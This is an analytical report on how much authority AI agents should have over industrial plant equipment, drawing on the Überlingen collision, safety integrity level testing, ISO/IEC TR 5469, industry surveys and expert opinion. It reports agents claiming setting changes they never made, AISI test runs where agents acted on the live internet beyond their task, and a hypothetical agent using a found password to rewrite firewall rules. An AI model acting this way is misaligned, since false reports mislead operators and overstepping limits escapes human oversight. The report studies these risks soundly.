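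The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness won't give an overseer the information she needs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more broadly that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because they are meant to work largely without people.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing collided near the German town of Überlingen about 35 seconds after the Boeing's pilot heard an order to descend. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which detects a likely collision and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

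The air traffic controller in Zurich who was responsible for both aircraft was working alone at two workstations. His colleague had gone to rest, which the company had tolerated at night for years. Technicians had taken part of the radar system out of service, and he didn't know that this had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen. The direct phone lines to neighbouring centres were down too. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and tried to call him, but couldn't get through.

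Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. "It says: climb," the Tupolev's copilot said, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who couldn't see the TCAS instructions, repeated his own and told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing's crew reported their own descent over the radio, but other transmissions drowned it out, and the controller said he never noticed it.

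The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed only TCAS or only the controller. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an aviation blog article, quotes the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft wouldn't have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's order came too late to ensure the required separation, but the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision. It would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at its original height.

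The crew had no clear rule to follow. Their operations manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and MiGFlug notes that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control. The BFU found the international regulations incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes. In October 2002 it recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. According to MiGFlug, the UN's civil aviation agency changed its rules in November 2003 so that TCAS takes precedence.

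People may not follow a rule even when it is clear. In June 2011, more than seven years after the rule to follow TCAS over a controller was introduced, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. Swiss investigators concluded that one crew had followed TCAS at first but then obeyed the controller, according to an Aviation Herald report reproduced in a forum post (Squawk7777, 2013).

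An agent and an operator could give opposite orders in a plant too. Suppose the agent blocks the laptop, and the operator lifts the block because she has spoken to the contractor. The agent then detects the same odd commands and blocks the laptop again. Or suppose she raises the flow of cooling water by hand and the agent restores an earlier, lower setting. Unless somebody has decided in advance whose order takes priority, the result will depend on who acted last.

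Plants shouldn't simply copy aviation's rule. TCAS overrides the controller because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their orders and choose from a few simple manoeuvres, while the controller may not know what either crew is doing. In the plant, the operator may know more than the agent. A sensible rule might be that her order overrides the agent's and the safety instrumented system overrides both. The plant would need an exception for when an intruder has taken over her account, because an order from her screen may then not be hers. She could confirm such an order at the local panel, which the intruder can't reach over the network.

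The operator also needs to know what the agent has done. The BFU recommended equipment that automatically shows controllers the orders TCAS gives, so they don't have to rely on a crew's radio message. For the pump, this would mean showing each of the agent's actions on the operator's main screen as it happens, so she doesn't unknowingly work against the agent.

### Making people better supervisors

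People who favour human control can answer that badly organised supervision is a reason to organise it better. They propose drills, fewer and better approvals, regular manual work and a second reviewer, though the evidence for these remedies is uneven.

#### Drills and training

The Überlingen collision offers some evidence that practice helps. The Tupolev's crew had trained on TCAS, but their simulators weren't equipped for practising with it, and the BFU recommended simulator or interactive computer training. The Boeing's crew reacted correctly, but they hadn't received a conflicting order, so comparing the two crews can't show how much difference practice would have made.

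Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that people who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong recommendations but missed just as many problems that the machine had failed to report. Training may therefore help the operator refuse a bad block without helping her notice an attack that the agent overlooked. To notice such attacks, she needs practice at reading the process itself, including drills in which the agent raises no alarm.

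Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving an overseer a break, different work or retraining when she misses them. This would at least show how often overseers miss errors, although they warn that an employer could also use the results to judge her performance. AI may also make it faster to prepare realistic attacks for drills. In a simulated test on a water treatment plant, PNNL researchers used their AI tool to work through an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours, which would normally take weeks.

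#### Fewer and better approvals

Designers can reduce fatigue by letting software check whatever needs no judgement and by grouping related actions into one request. They can have the operator record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor her. Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas from earlier research on human-computer interaction, but they don't say how much each one helps, and they note early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Recording a view first also takes time, so it's practical for an operator who has 16 minutes to decide but not for one who has 90 seconds.

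Fewer approvals may also leave her out of practice. If the agent asks for approval only twice a year, she won't tire of its requests, but she may forget how to judge them. Fake requests mixed in with the real ones could keep her in practice, as long as the plant makes sure that approving a fake one doesn't affect the process.

#### Time in manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people who briefly took a task back from the automation were better afterwards at noticing when it failed. This is encouraging, but the result comes from an experiment and doesn't show how often plant operators need to practise to keep a skill for years.

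Practicing manual control also has drawbacks. The AI system at the Yokkaichi chemical plant used 40% less steam than manual control, so a manual shift there would use about two thirds more steam than an automatic one. If operators ran one shift in 20 by hand, steam use would rise by about 3%. Many owners might accept that increase to keep operators able to take over, although manual control of a difficult process carries some risk.

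#### A second reviewer

The BFU recommended that at least two controllers be on active duty in Zurich at all times. A colleague could have handled the other aircraft that was distracting the controller, and might have seen the conflict earlier. This is good evidence for sharing the work, but weaker evidence on whether a second person catches the first one's mistakes.

The Tupolev already had several people in the cockpit, and its copilot, who had no official function on that flight, questioned the descent twice, but nobody took up his objection. Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem that the machine hadn't reported. So a second reviewer probably needs separate evidence and the power to stop the action, or she may just accept what the same screen shows. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer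 shouldn't benefit from approving the action, which would rule out a production manager with a target to meet.

A small water company can't put two people on every night shift, but several companies could share a reviewer who is awake and knows industrial networks. The reviewer would have to know each site well enough to tell what a block would cut off, and to decide before the agent's holding action expired.

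## Whether an agent's reliability can be shown in advance

An operator who lacks the time or evidence to decide might reasonably leave the decision to an AI agent, if someone could show beforehand that the agent rarely goes wrong. Safety engineers already quantify how rarely emergency valves and shutdown systems fail before a plant relies on them. In principle, they could do the same for an AI agent.

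### The number a safety function has to meet

IEC 61508, the main standard for safety functions, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that is needed only occasionally, each level sets a range for the average probability of failure on demand. A demand is any occasion when the function is needed, such as when pressure reaches the point at which a valve must open.

| Level | Permitted probability of failure on demand | Failure-free trials needed to show the top of the range |
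|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The valve in the IEC's example has to make ruptures 150 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 150 times it is needed, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2. For a function that works continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

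Meeting the numerical failure target is only part of what IEC 61508 requires. A valve can fail at random because a part wears out, but software fails because somebody made a mistake in it, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions return. Engineers call this a systematic failure. To limit such failures, the standard also sets rules for how developers specify, write and check software, and the rules get stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). A supplier therefore can't earn a SIL for an agent just by running it many times, although a long series of tests would still be useful evidence.

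### Three thousand trials without a failure

The right-hand column of the table comes from a short calculation. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each demand, the chance that it gets through *n* demands without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that *p* is below some limit needs enough trials that an agent exactly at the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all:

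(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*

A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the agent fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the 1 in 1,000 limit.

Real attacks are too rare to supply the trials. The invented plant, with one attack every 100 days, would need about 820 years to collect 3,000. Staging one attack an hour on real equipment, around the clock, would take 125 days. A hundred copies of a simulator running at the same rate could finish in 30 hours, so the number of trials isn't the main obstacle.

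For a controller that runs all the time, the tester counts hours instead. The learned controller at Yokkaichi ran for 840 hours in its first test. If it had no dangerous failures in that time, the test shows with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less often than about once every 280 hours. To support a SIL 1 claim, it would have to run for about 34 years without a dangerous failure. The plant didn't need that proof because it relied on its conventional protections to prevent an accident.

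### Why the count may not hold

The calculation works only if the trials are independent and representative of what the agent will face, and if the agent does not change afterwards. All three conditions are hard to meet.

A new model needs both a new count and a new working record, and smaller changes can also affect how an agent performs. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) gave four language models a text describing a real air-handling plant and tested them on problems from the plant's records. The models scored an average of 0.777 out of about 1. Shuffling the text's sentences lowered the average to 0.685. The study also offered the plant knowledge through a tool that the models could query, which one model used in all 27 of its trials and another in only two. So a plant that rewrites its agent's instructions, or moves them from the prompt to a database, may have to start counting again.

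Fixing a fault can also invalidate the count from earlier trials. Engineers usually design conventional protections so that they can check each one separately. But training a model to handle one hazard may change how it handles another, and a tester who repeats only the failed trial won't notice the change.

The count also goes out of date when the process changes, as a count of a detector's false alarms does. If the model keeps learning, its behaviour also moves away from what the testers approved.

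Rare situations are the hardest to represent in tests. If an agent always fails in a situation that arises on one demand in 10,000, a random set of 3,000 trials has a 74% chance of missing that situation. Testers could add rare cases deliberately, but only the ones somebody has thought of. Sharma and Pursiainen expect that, in conditions no rule or training covers, AI in infrastructure may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

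An agent's reliability is even harder to show in advance when it faces an intruder, because he doesn't choose his attacks at random. If the agent fails in one case out of 1,000 and the intruder finds out which, he can use that case every time, and the agent's failure rate against him is 100%. A probability of failure on demand makes sense for a valve because the pressure on it isn't chosen to exploit its weak point. For an agent that defends a network, the figure describes its performance against the testers' attacks, and a determined attacker may succeed much more often than they did.

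### What the standards accept

The main document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it describes methods and problems but sets no requirements. TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

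TR 5469 gives an example of how to classify AI by what it does and how well engineers can assure it. It sorts what the AI does into four main levels, shown here with examples from the chemical works.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system | Deciding when to open the emergency valve, or checking the system's sensors |
| B | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | Helping to write the shutdown logic |
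| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Adjusting the pump, which changes how often the shutdown system has to act |
| D | Separated so well that it can't affect the safety function | Drafting reports from a copy of the plant's data |

The second part sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, the committee knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough.

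Class I is acceptable at every level, and Class II is acceptable with suitable extra requirements. Class III has no accepted route at levels A to C, so it is limited to level D. At levels A to C, the AI must also do all its learning during development. A security product that keeps learning from the plant's traffic would therefore be limited to level D, whatever its class.

The committee expects deep learning models to fall into Class II or III. A small frozen model that recognises odd traffic may well be Class II, but a language-model agent with a broad goal and many tools looks more like Class III, because nobody can list the properties it would need. The agent that can block connections to the pump controller is level C, because a wrong block could leave the vessel short of cooling and force the shutdown system to act. If that agent is Class III, it has no accepted route at level C.

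This caution is warranted for Level C. If an agent's mistakes raised the pressure in the IEC's vessel to the danger point once a year instead of once in ten years, the vessel would rupture about once in 150 years instead of once in 1,500, even with the same valve. To show with 95% confidence that the agent's mistakes would do this less than once in ten years, the owner would need 30 years of operation without such a mistake, or one year at 30 identical plants.

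#### Building around the agent

An owner can narrow the agent until it fits Class II, or separate it from the process until it fits level D. TR 5469 describes three designs that help with this:

- A monitor detects when the AI may be acting unsafely and switches to a backup built without AI.
- A supervisor keeps the AI's output within safe limits.
- Several models do the same job and a voting rule combines their answers.

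The backup may simply switch the power off, which works for a press but not for a cooling pump. The supervisor provides the runtime assurance that bounded autonomy relies on, so people have to prove less about the agent itself. But the committee warns that very tight limits can make an AI component do little more than follow the limiter, in which case it adds nothing to the plant. Having several models vote helps only if they fail in different cases, and models trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes.

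The committee prioritizes a design that can tolerate a failure over improving the AI alone. That priority seems right for an agent, because engineers can read and test a short list of permitted actions far more thoroughly than they can a language model.

#### The successor standard

ISO and IEC are turning this work into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, engineers are meant to use Part 1 with existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, and AI used to design safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, says the document also discusses in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, which matters a great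 deal for the pump agent.

The third part, which gives examples of use, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A supplier can't yet claim that its agent meets the finished series. Even when the series is complete, requiring thorough testing won't provide a test that works for Class III.

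### Agents in charge of real equipment

Joo and Kim also let language models change settings on the air-handling plant itself. The plant belongs to a Korean research institute and uses commercial equipment and a programmable logic controller to dry air for a test chamber. Several research groups use the plant every day.

The agents had to either raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber, a measure of its moisture, into a band 3°C wide, or raise the chamber's temperature by about 0.6°C. A large open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did both tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did some of the dew-point runs. In each run, the agent could change only one setting, and a safety layer checked every command against fixed limits before passing it on. The agent was given the goal but had to learn from refused commands which setting it could change and how far.

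| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Dew-point runs that reached the band | 8 of 8, within 21 minutes of the first accepted command |
| Temperature runs that reached the band | 4 of 6, about an hour after the first command |
| Commands that the safety layer refused | 25 of 61 |
| Runs in which the agent reported changes it had not made | At least 4 of 14 |

Twelve successes in 14 runs is encouraging for such a new technology, but the sample is very small. The true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. Even if all 14 runs had succeeded, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 19%, which is nearly twice the most lenient limit for SIL 1. Missing a temperature target is also much less serious than failing to prevent an explosion, so the agent's failure rate isn't strictly comparable with the SIL 1 limit.

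Fifteen of the refused commands named a setting that the run didn't allow, and nobody had told the agent which one was allowed. Eleven of those 15 concerned the temperature of the chilled water, which the plant's own documents advise adjusting together with the supply air, so an engineer might have tried the same thing. The 41% is therefore not a rate of dangerous commands. But as Joo and Kim point out, an agent tries to change every setting that its knowledge connects to the goal, and without the safety layer these commands would have gone to the controller.

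The false reports are more worrying. In one temperature run, the agent issued no command for three hours and ten minutes but reported making five changes. For four of them, it also gave the values it had supposedly read back. When it noticed that the setting hadn't moved, it blamed the plant. An operator relying on the agent's messages would have believed that it was working. The safety layer's log was accurate, so operators should monitor that log instead of the agent's account. GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer unsupported claims than GLM-5.2. It was also one of the two judges, though their scores for the runs agreed closely.

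The tests on past records cover more cases. Joo and Kim built nine problems, four of them from real incidents, and identified the most tempting wrong conclusion in each. The four models avoided that conclusion in 60.5% of trials without the text about the plant and in 80.2% with it. GLM-5.2 avoided it in 97.8% of trials with the text. Its error rate of about 2% is impressive for a model that nobody trained for this plant, and would fall within the SIL 1 range if every error were a failed demand. But the rate comes from nine problems that the researchers chose, and on some of them the models made no errors even without the text.

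#### What a simulator leaves out

Other researchers test an agent's plans in a simulator before it acts. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), agents propose a way to recover from a fault, and software checks whether the plan breaks any limit in a simulated plant. If the agents don't find a safe plan in the time allowed, the safety system takes over. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) applies a similar rule to a production line, where every change the language model suggests has to pass a simulated safety test before it reaches the machines.

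Such a check is only as accurate as the simulator. TR 5469 lists delays in the hardware and failures that spread from one part to the next among things that are hard to simulate. It also recommends real-world tests, partly to confirm that the simulator is right.

The Korean plant offers more ordinary examples. Both temperature runs that missed the band began after other people's daytime experiments had left the chamber unusually warm. One of the plant's dew-point sensors reads high, and the staff know to ignore it. Its humidity sensors are unreliable in the very dry air in which the plant mostly runs. Someone building a simulator could include all this, but only after learning about it from the plant. An event like the contractor's van breaking down would be even harder to simulate.

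Real experiments also have limits. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes tests on small laboratory systems that change slowly and operate within narrow ranges. It recommends that language-model agents start as advisers on non-critical matters before they control anything directly.

### Staying within the task

An agent can reach its goal and still do something nobody authorised. Suppose the pump agent has to keep an intruder out, and every block it is allowed to apply fails. If it finds an engineer's password in an old maintenance ticket and uses it to rewrite the firewall rules, it may well stop the intruder. A test that counted only successful defences would pass it. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging the advice of industrial agents, makes the general point that completing a task doesn't imply safe behaviour, and assesses the safety of each proposed action separately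 from task completion.

The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which described an incident in its own tests in August 2026 (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The institute gave seven AI models a cybersecurity challenge, for 122 runs in total. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet without authorisation or instruction. The institute found no resulting harm but considered the behaviour serious and new.

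AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, but other agents went beyond the task even with correct instructions. Nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid this use of the internet.

The public can't buy the models in these configurations, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so ten out of 122 is not a failure rate for commercial products. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, gives the same warning.

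The figure would be a poor estimate even for the same test. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the tenth was among the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in a combined 44 runs, which is still consistent with a rate of up to about 7%. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. A tester who used these numbers in the calculation for failure-free trials would get a largely meaningless answer.

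The incident does show that a plant can't assume an agent with a legitimate task will stay within it. The owner should test for this separately, and AISI's experience suggests how. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks may push models towards breaking the rules, so the test should include attacks the agent can't stop with its permitted actions. The correct response is to tell the operator and do nothing else. If the agent tries anything more, the owner should record it, even if the checker refuses the command and no harm follows.

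*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes measuring how often agents take unsafe actions, whether they wait for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt them. The results would then be used as evidence in safety analysis. These measurements would help, but they too require thousands of representative trials.

Investigators also need a shared definition of the incidents they count. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published voluntary practices that define a "control incident", according to Eurasia Review. The term covers a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or oversight and that neither an operator nor an attacker directed. The practices are mainly for people who train and test advanced models, but a plant could keep the same kind of record to distinguish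 an agent that exceeded its task from one that an intruder had deceived. The two problems have different remedies, so a plant that confused them might fix the wrong thing.

AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on a model obeying its limits. So at a plant, a good test result doesn't justify giving the agent access to equipment it isn't supposed to use.

### Comparing the agent with an operator

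The strongest reply to all this is that nobody asks the same of people. The night operator at the chemical works has never handled 3,000 simulated intrusions without a mistake, and no plant would require that before giving her a shift. If she would misjudge one attack in ten and the agent one in twenty, requiring the agent to misjudge no more than one in 1,000 keeps the worse decision-maker in charge, and people may be hurt as a result.

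This argument has a precedent in safety engineering. TR 5469's criteria for accepting a risk include GAMAB (a French acronym), under which a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. A comparison with people also needs less testing, at least when people often fail. If the operator fails in 10% of cases and the agent in 5%, a tester would need to run each through about 430 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one drill a week, this would take a single plant more than eight years, but ten similar plants could share the work and finish in ten months. If the operator failed in only 1% of cases and the agent in 0.5%, each would need about 4,700 scenarios, and the comparison would lose most of this advantage.

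To compare the operator and the agent fairly, the tester should give both the same situations, evidence and authority to act. Comparing the agent with a tired operator who has forty alarms to deal with and no access to the work schedule would be unfair. The situations should include rare ones, and some nights when nothing is wrong. The tester should count needless responses as well as missed attacks, and give more weight to mistakes that could injure someone.

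The test should also include the alternatives the plant would consider, such as an operator advised by the agent, or a fixed rule that blocks any unscheduled laptop at night. The agent may do better than the operator but worse than the rule. Such a test is possible, since Nyberg and colleagues have compared agents, hand-written rules and people on a virtual office network. But a plant would need a test in which a wrong decision affects a physical process.

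An average can also hide a flaw that many sites share, as in the example of the solar farms. If the operators at 100 plants each fail in one case out of 100, they will mostly fail at different times, but 100 copies of an agent with the same failure rate could all fail on the same night. The comparison should therefore cover the whole group of plants, not just a typical one.

People who favour the human comparison also tend to overlook how plants deal with unreliable operators. When engineers estimate accident risk, they commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten. They accept such a high failure rate because they rely on a safety instrumented system, rather than the operator, to prevent the worst outcomes, and they require that system to meet a specified safety integrity level (SIL).

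An agent that proves as good as the operator has therefore earned the same limited trust that the plant gives her. It could take over some of her responses to alarms, such as blocking a laptop, if the safety system would still protect the vessel after a mistake. It would not have earned the right to replace or override that system, because engineers wouldn't let an operator with her record do so. For the ten-minute block, comparing the agent with the operator seems the fairer test, and a few hundred good drills might be enough to decide it. For stopping the cooling pump, where a mistake could itself cause the accident, being slightly better than a person who fails one time in ten is far from enough.

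## What operators allow today and how far experts agree

Plant owners are already deciding how much authority to give AI, mostly without evidence from thousands of trials or a fair comparison with their human operators. Published figures on what they allow come mostly from surveys by companies that sell to them. These figures are easy to misread because "autonomous" can describe software that only monitors a network or software that intervenes in it.

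### Why one survey finds 23% and another 5%

Honeywell, which makes industrial control systems, surveyed more than 600 people who lead cybersecurity, compliance or operations in sectors such as energy, healthcare and shipping. *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) reports that 72% used AI to detect threats. The shares with autonomous or agentic operation were 23% for threat detection, 23% for continuous monitoring and 19% for keeping an inventory of equipment. An autonomous detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, but it doesn't need access to a pump to detect threats.

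A second survey found much less adoption. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a July press release, reports that 5.0% of respondents had agentic AI for OT security in production and 16.2% had it in pilots or proofs of concept. The analyst firm Takepoint Research ran the survey, and the trade publication Industrial Cyber sponsored it with two security vendors, Nozomi and BlastWave. The release doesn't say how many people answered.

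In its *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026), Takepoint Research asked whether organisations had deployed or formally evaluated AI that acts without a person directing each step, in any part of OT security. This category is closer to intervention than Honeywell's, but it would include agents that only sort alerts and draft reports, and agents that work out their own steps but wait for the operator's approval before blocking anything. The share of respondents who let an agent intervene in a plant without approval is therefore probably below 5%.

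Wording explains only part of the gap. Of Takepoint's respondents, 33.8% used AI for threat detection and alerting, compared with 72% of Honeywell's, so the two groups seem to have differed in more than their attitude to autonomy. Takepoint used an open online form and offered participants early access to the results. Honeywell asked leaders, who may overestimate their own programmes: 88% called their OT security mature, but only 21% had a complete inventory of their OT equipment. Some of Honeywell's respondents may also have counted pilots as autonomous operation. Takepoint's pilots and production systems together come to about 21%, close to Honeywell's figure for autonomous operation.

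### Blocking, shutdown and control

It is hard to find a survey that measures how often AI agents block connections or stop equipment on their own, and neither of the two cited here does. The nearest figure comes from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, which surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders. According to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026), 15% contain incidents within minutes through automation, up from 10% a year earlier, and 51% want to within the next year. In Britain, the security firm Bridewell commissioned a survey of 600 security professionals in critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* reports that 36% use AI to automate incident response, but the sectors surveyed included finance and central government.

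Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations surveyed by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, used or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the operational deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection.

A "yes" in these surveys can mean something quite modest. The last column gives an invented example for each.

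| Survey and what it counted | Share | A modest system that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell: autonomous or agentic threat detection | 23% | Software that raises alerts by itself |
| Takepoint Research: agentic AI in production for OT security | 5.0% | An agent that sorts alerts |
| Palo Alto Networks: incidents contained in minutes through automation | 15% | A fixed rule that isolates an office computer |
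| Bridewell: AI used to automate incident response | 36% | A bank's tool that quarantines emails |
| SANS: operational AI deployments that can write to control systems | 26% | A tool that adjusts a fan to save electricity |

Another 26% in the SANS survey didn't know whether their AI could write to the control system. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, explains that the AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor are typically separate parties, and none of them documents what the combined system can do. Owners who don't know may have given an agent the power to act without deciding to. Takepoint found that only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped and reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity.

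In November 2026 Timo Lindfors, who heads the network business at the IT integrator Advania, told the trade site ETN that he knew of no industrial network in Finland that AI changes without human approval. He was talking only about changes to networks, so a learned controller like the one at Yokkaichi would not contradict him. He can't know every plant, but an integrator is well placed to hear of such cases, and Advania had just surveyed the market.

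Lindfors says Advania's customers instead want the AI to explain what it proposes to do, why, and what could go wrong. Staff then either make the change or let the AI carry it out. In many critical environments a second expert already has to check a change before the first one makes it. Lindfors would hold AI to the same standard and require it to first present a plan for undoing the change.

Some process plants have tested more autonomy. According to ManufacturingTomorrow, Honeywell piloted an autonomous control room at Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi. Honeywell says the system could run a furnace and a gas unit without human intervention in specific failure scenarios. At Chevron's El Segundo refinery, by contrast, Honeywell's software recommends actions to the operator when a critical alarm sounds.

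### Is there a consensus?

People who work on AI in industrial plants increasingly say that fully autonomous response is hard to justify where physical safety is at stake. Most published advice agrees that a person should approve any action with serious physical effects before an AI agent takes it. There is much less agreement that an agent should never respond alone in a plant.

Government agencies provide the most considered support, with guidance that reserves high-impact actions for human approval. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since added general advice on agents, telling organisations to assess how much autonomy a system needs and to be able to shut the agent down in an emergency, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

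Practitioners mostly agree, but they ask for different safeguards. Hoffman wants software between the AI and the controller that rejects values outside the equipment's limits and caps how fast values can change. Hoffman also wants a person to approve safety-related changes. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that a human should be able to "review, interrupt, or redirect" a response that could cause operational harm. This condition is weaker than Hoffman's because an operator who can interrupt a response need not have approved it. The IT company Atos wants AI to support decisions before anyone trusts it to execute them.

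Surveys show what people do and worry about, which is only indirect evidence of what they think is justified. In Takepoint's survey, 69.9% of respondents believed that the benefits of AI in industrial cybersecurity outweigh the risks, but about half of those also saw material risks, including the need for human oversight. Low adoption doesn't prove opposition either, because adoption figures don't distinguish plants that decided against an agent from plants that have nobody to install one. Respondents to the SANS survey named a lack of AI skills and doubts about whether they could trust AI as the two biggest limits on using it for defence.

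Research gives the claim the least direct support, because many researchers are trying to build autonomous defenders rather than asking whether plants should use them. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one from KTH, a Swedish university. It runs on a software replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. The agent uses six counts of network traffic to estimate how far an intruder has got. It can do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset the process that runs one of the tanks, or reset every machine in two parts of the network at once.

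The best version did almost as well as an agent that could see the true state of the network, but it relied on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a plant would not normally have. The researchers had 40,000 measurements, taken every 30 seconds over 14 days. To model how traffic varies with the full state of the network, they would have needed about 100 million, which would take 95 years to collect at the same rate. A reset can briefly interrupt production, and the researchers left operational safety for future work. Their study shows that an agent can learn when to intervene in a replica, but not that letting it reset a real tank would be safe.

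### Where the agreement breaks down

Experts disagree most about whether AI should block a network connection on its own. Bugal would automate some responses under human supervision, and Darktrace sells software that cuts connections without human approval. The agencies' advice would probably rule out such automatic blocking for a pump controller. Lindfors takes a middle position and would start AI on tasks whose effects staff can contain. He would also like bad changes to be reversed automatically.

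Experts divide differently over process optimisation. In its *2026 State of Industrial AI Report*, Cisco, which sells the network equipment such a change would need, argues that using AI at scale requires moving from human-in-the-loop workflows to decisions between machines. Cisco surveyed more than 1,000 decision-makers and found that 61% were deploying AI at scale in industrial operations, but that figure covers uses ranging from quality inspection to robotics. Hoffman's advice would allow something similar, because he asks for a person's approval only for safety-related changes. An AI system could make ordinary adjustments alone if they passed the software checks.

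Experts disagree less explicitly about emergencies that leave no time for approval, because most of their advice barely covers them. Requiring a person to approve each dangerous action implies that conventional protection will handle whatever can't wait. Cisco argues for faster machine decisions but doesn't show that an AI agent would do better in an emergency than a fixed rule.

### Dissent inside the agencies

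Some of the clearest dissent comes from the NCSC, one of the agencies that signed the cautious guidance. It plans a national defence system called Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, envisages agents that may not need human intervention to defend networks, Computer Weekly reports. The director of GCHQ, the UK signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, wants the system to be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

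These positions are compatible, because the guidance is about what organisations should do now and Cyber Shield is still a plan. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use confidently in production among the plan's requirements, and each organisation would keep control of its own agents. Fixing a weakness in a government server is also far less dangerous than stopping a pump. But the NCSC evidently doesn't object in principle to autonomous defence of critical infrastructure. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do but can still do much with it.

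Anthony Lui of Cognizant thinks systems can act alone at 3 a.m., but he dissents only in part. In advice published by Cognizant, he recommends letting agents work out what broke and how to fix it, while fixed yes-or-no checks control how the fix is carried out. A person would still approve major changes.

### How much the agreement is worth

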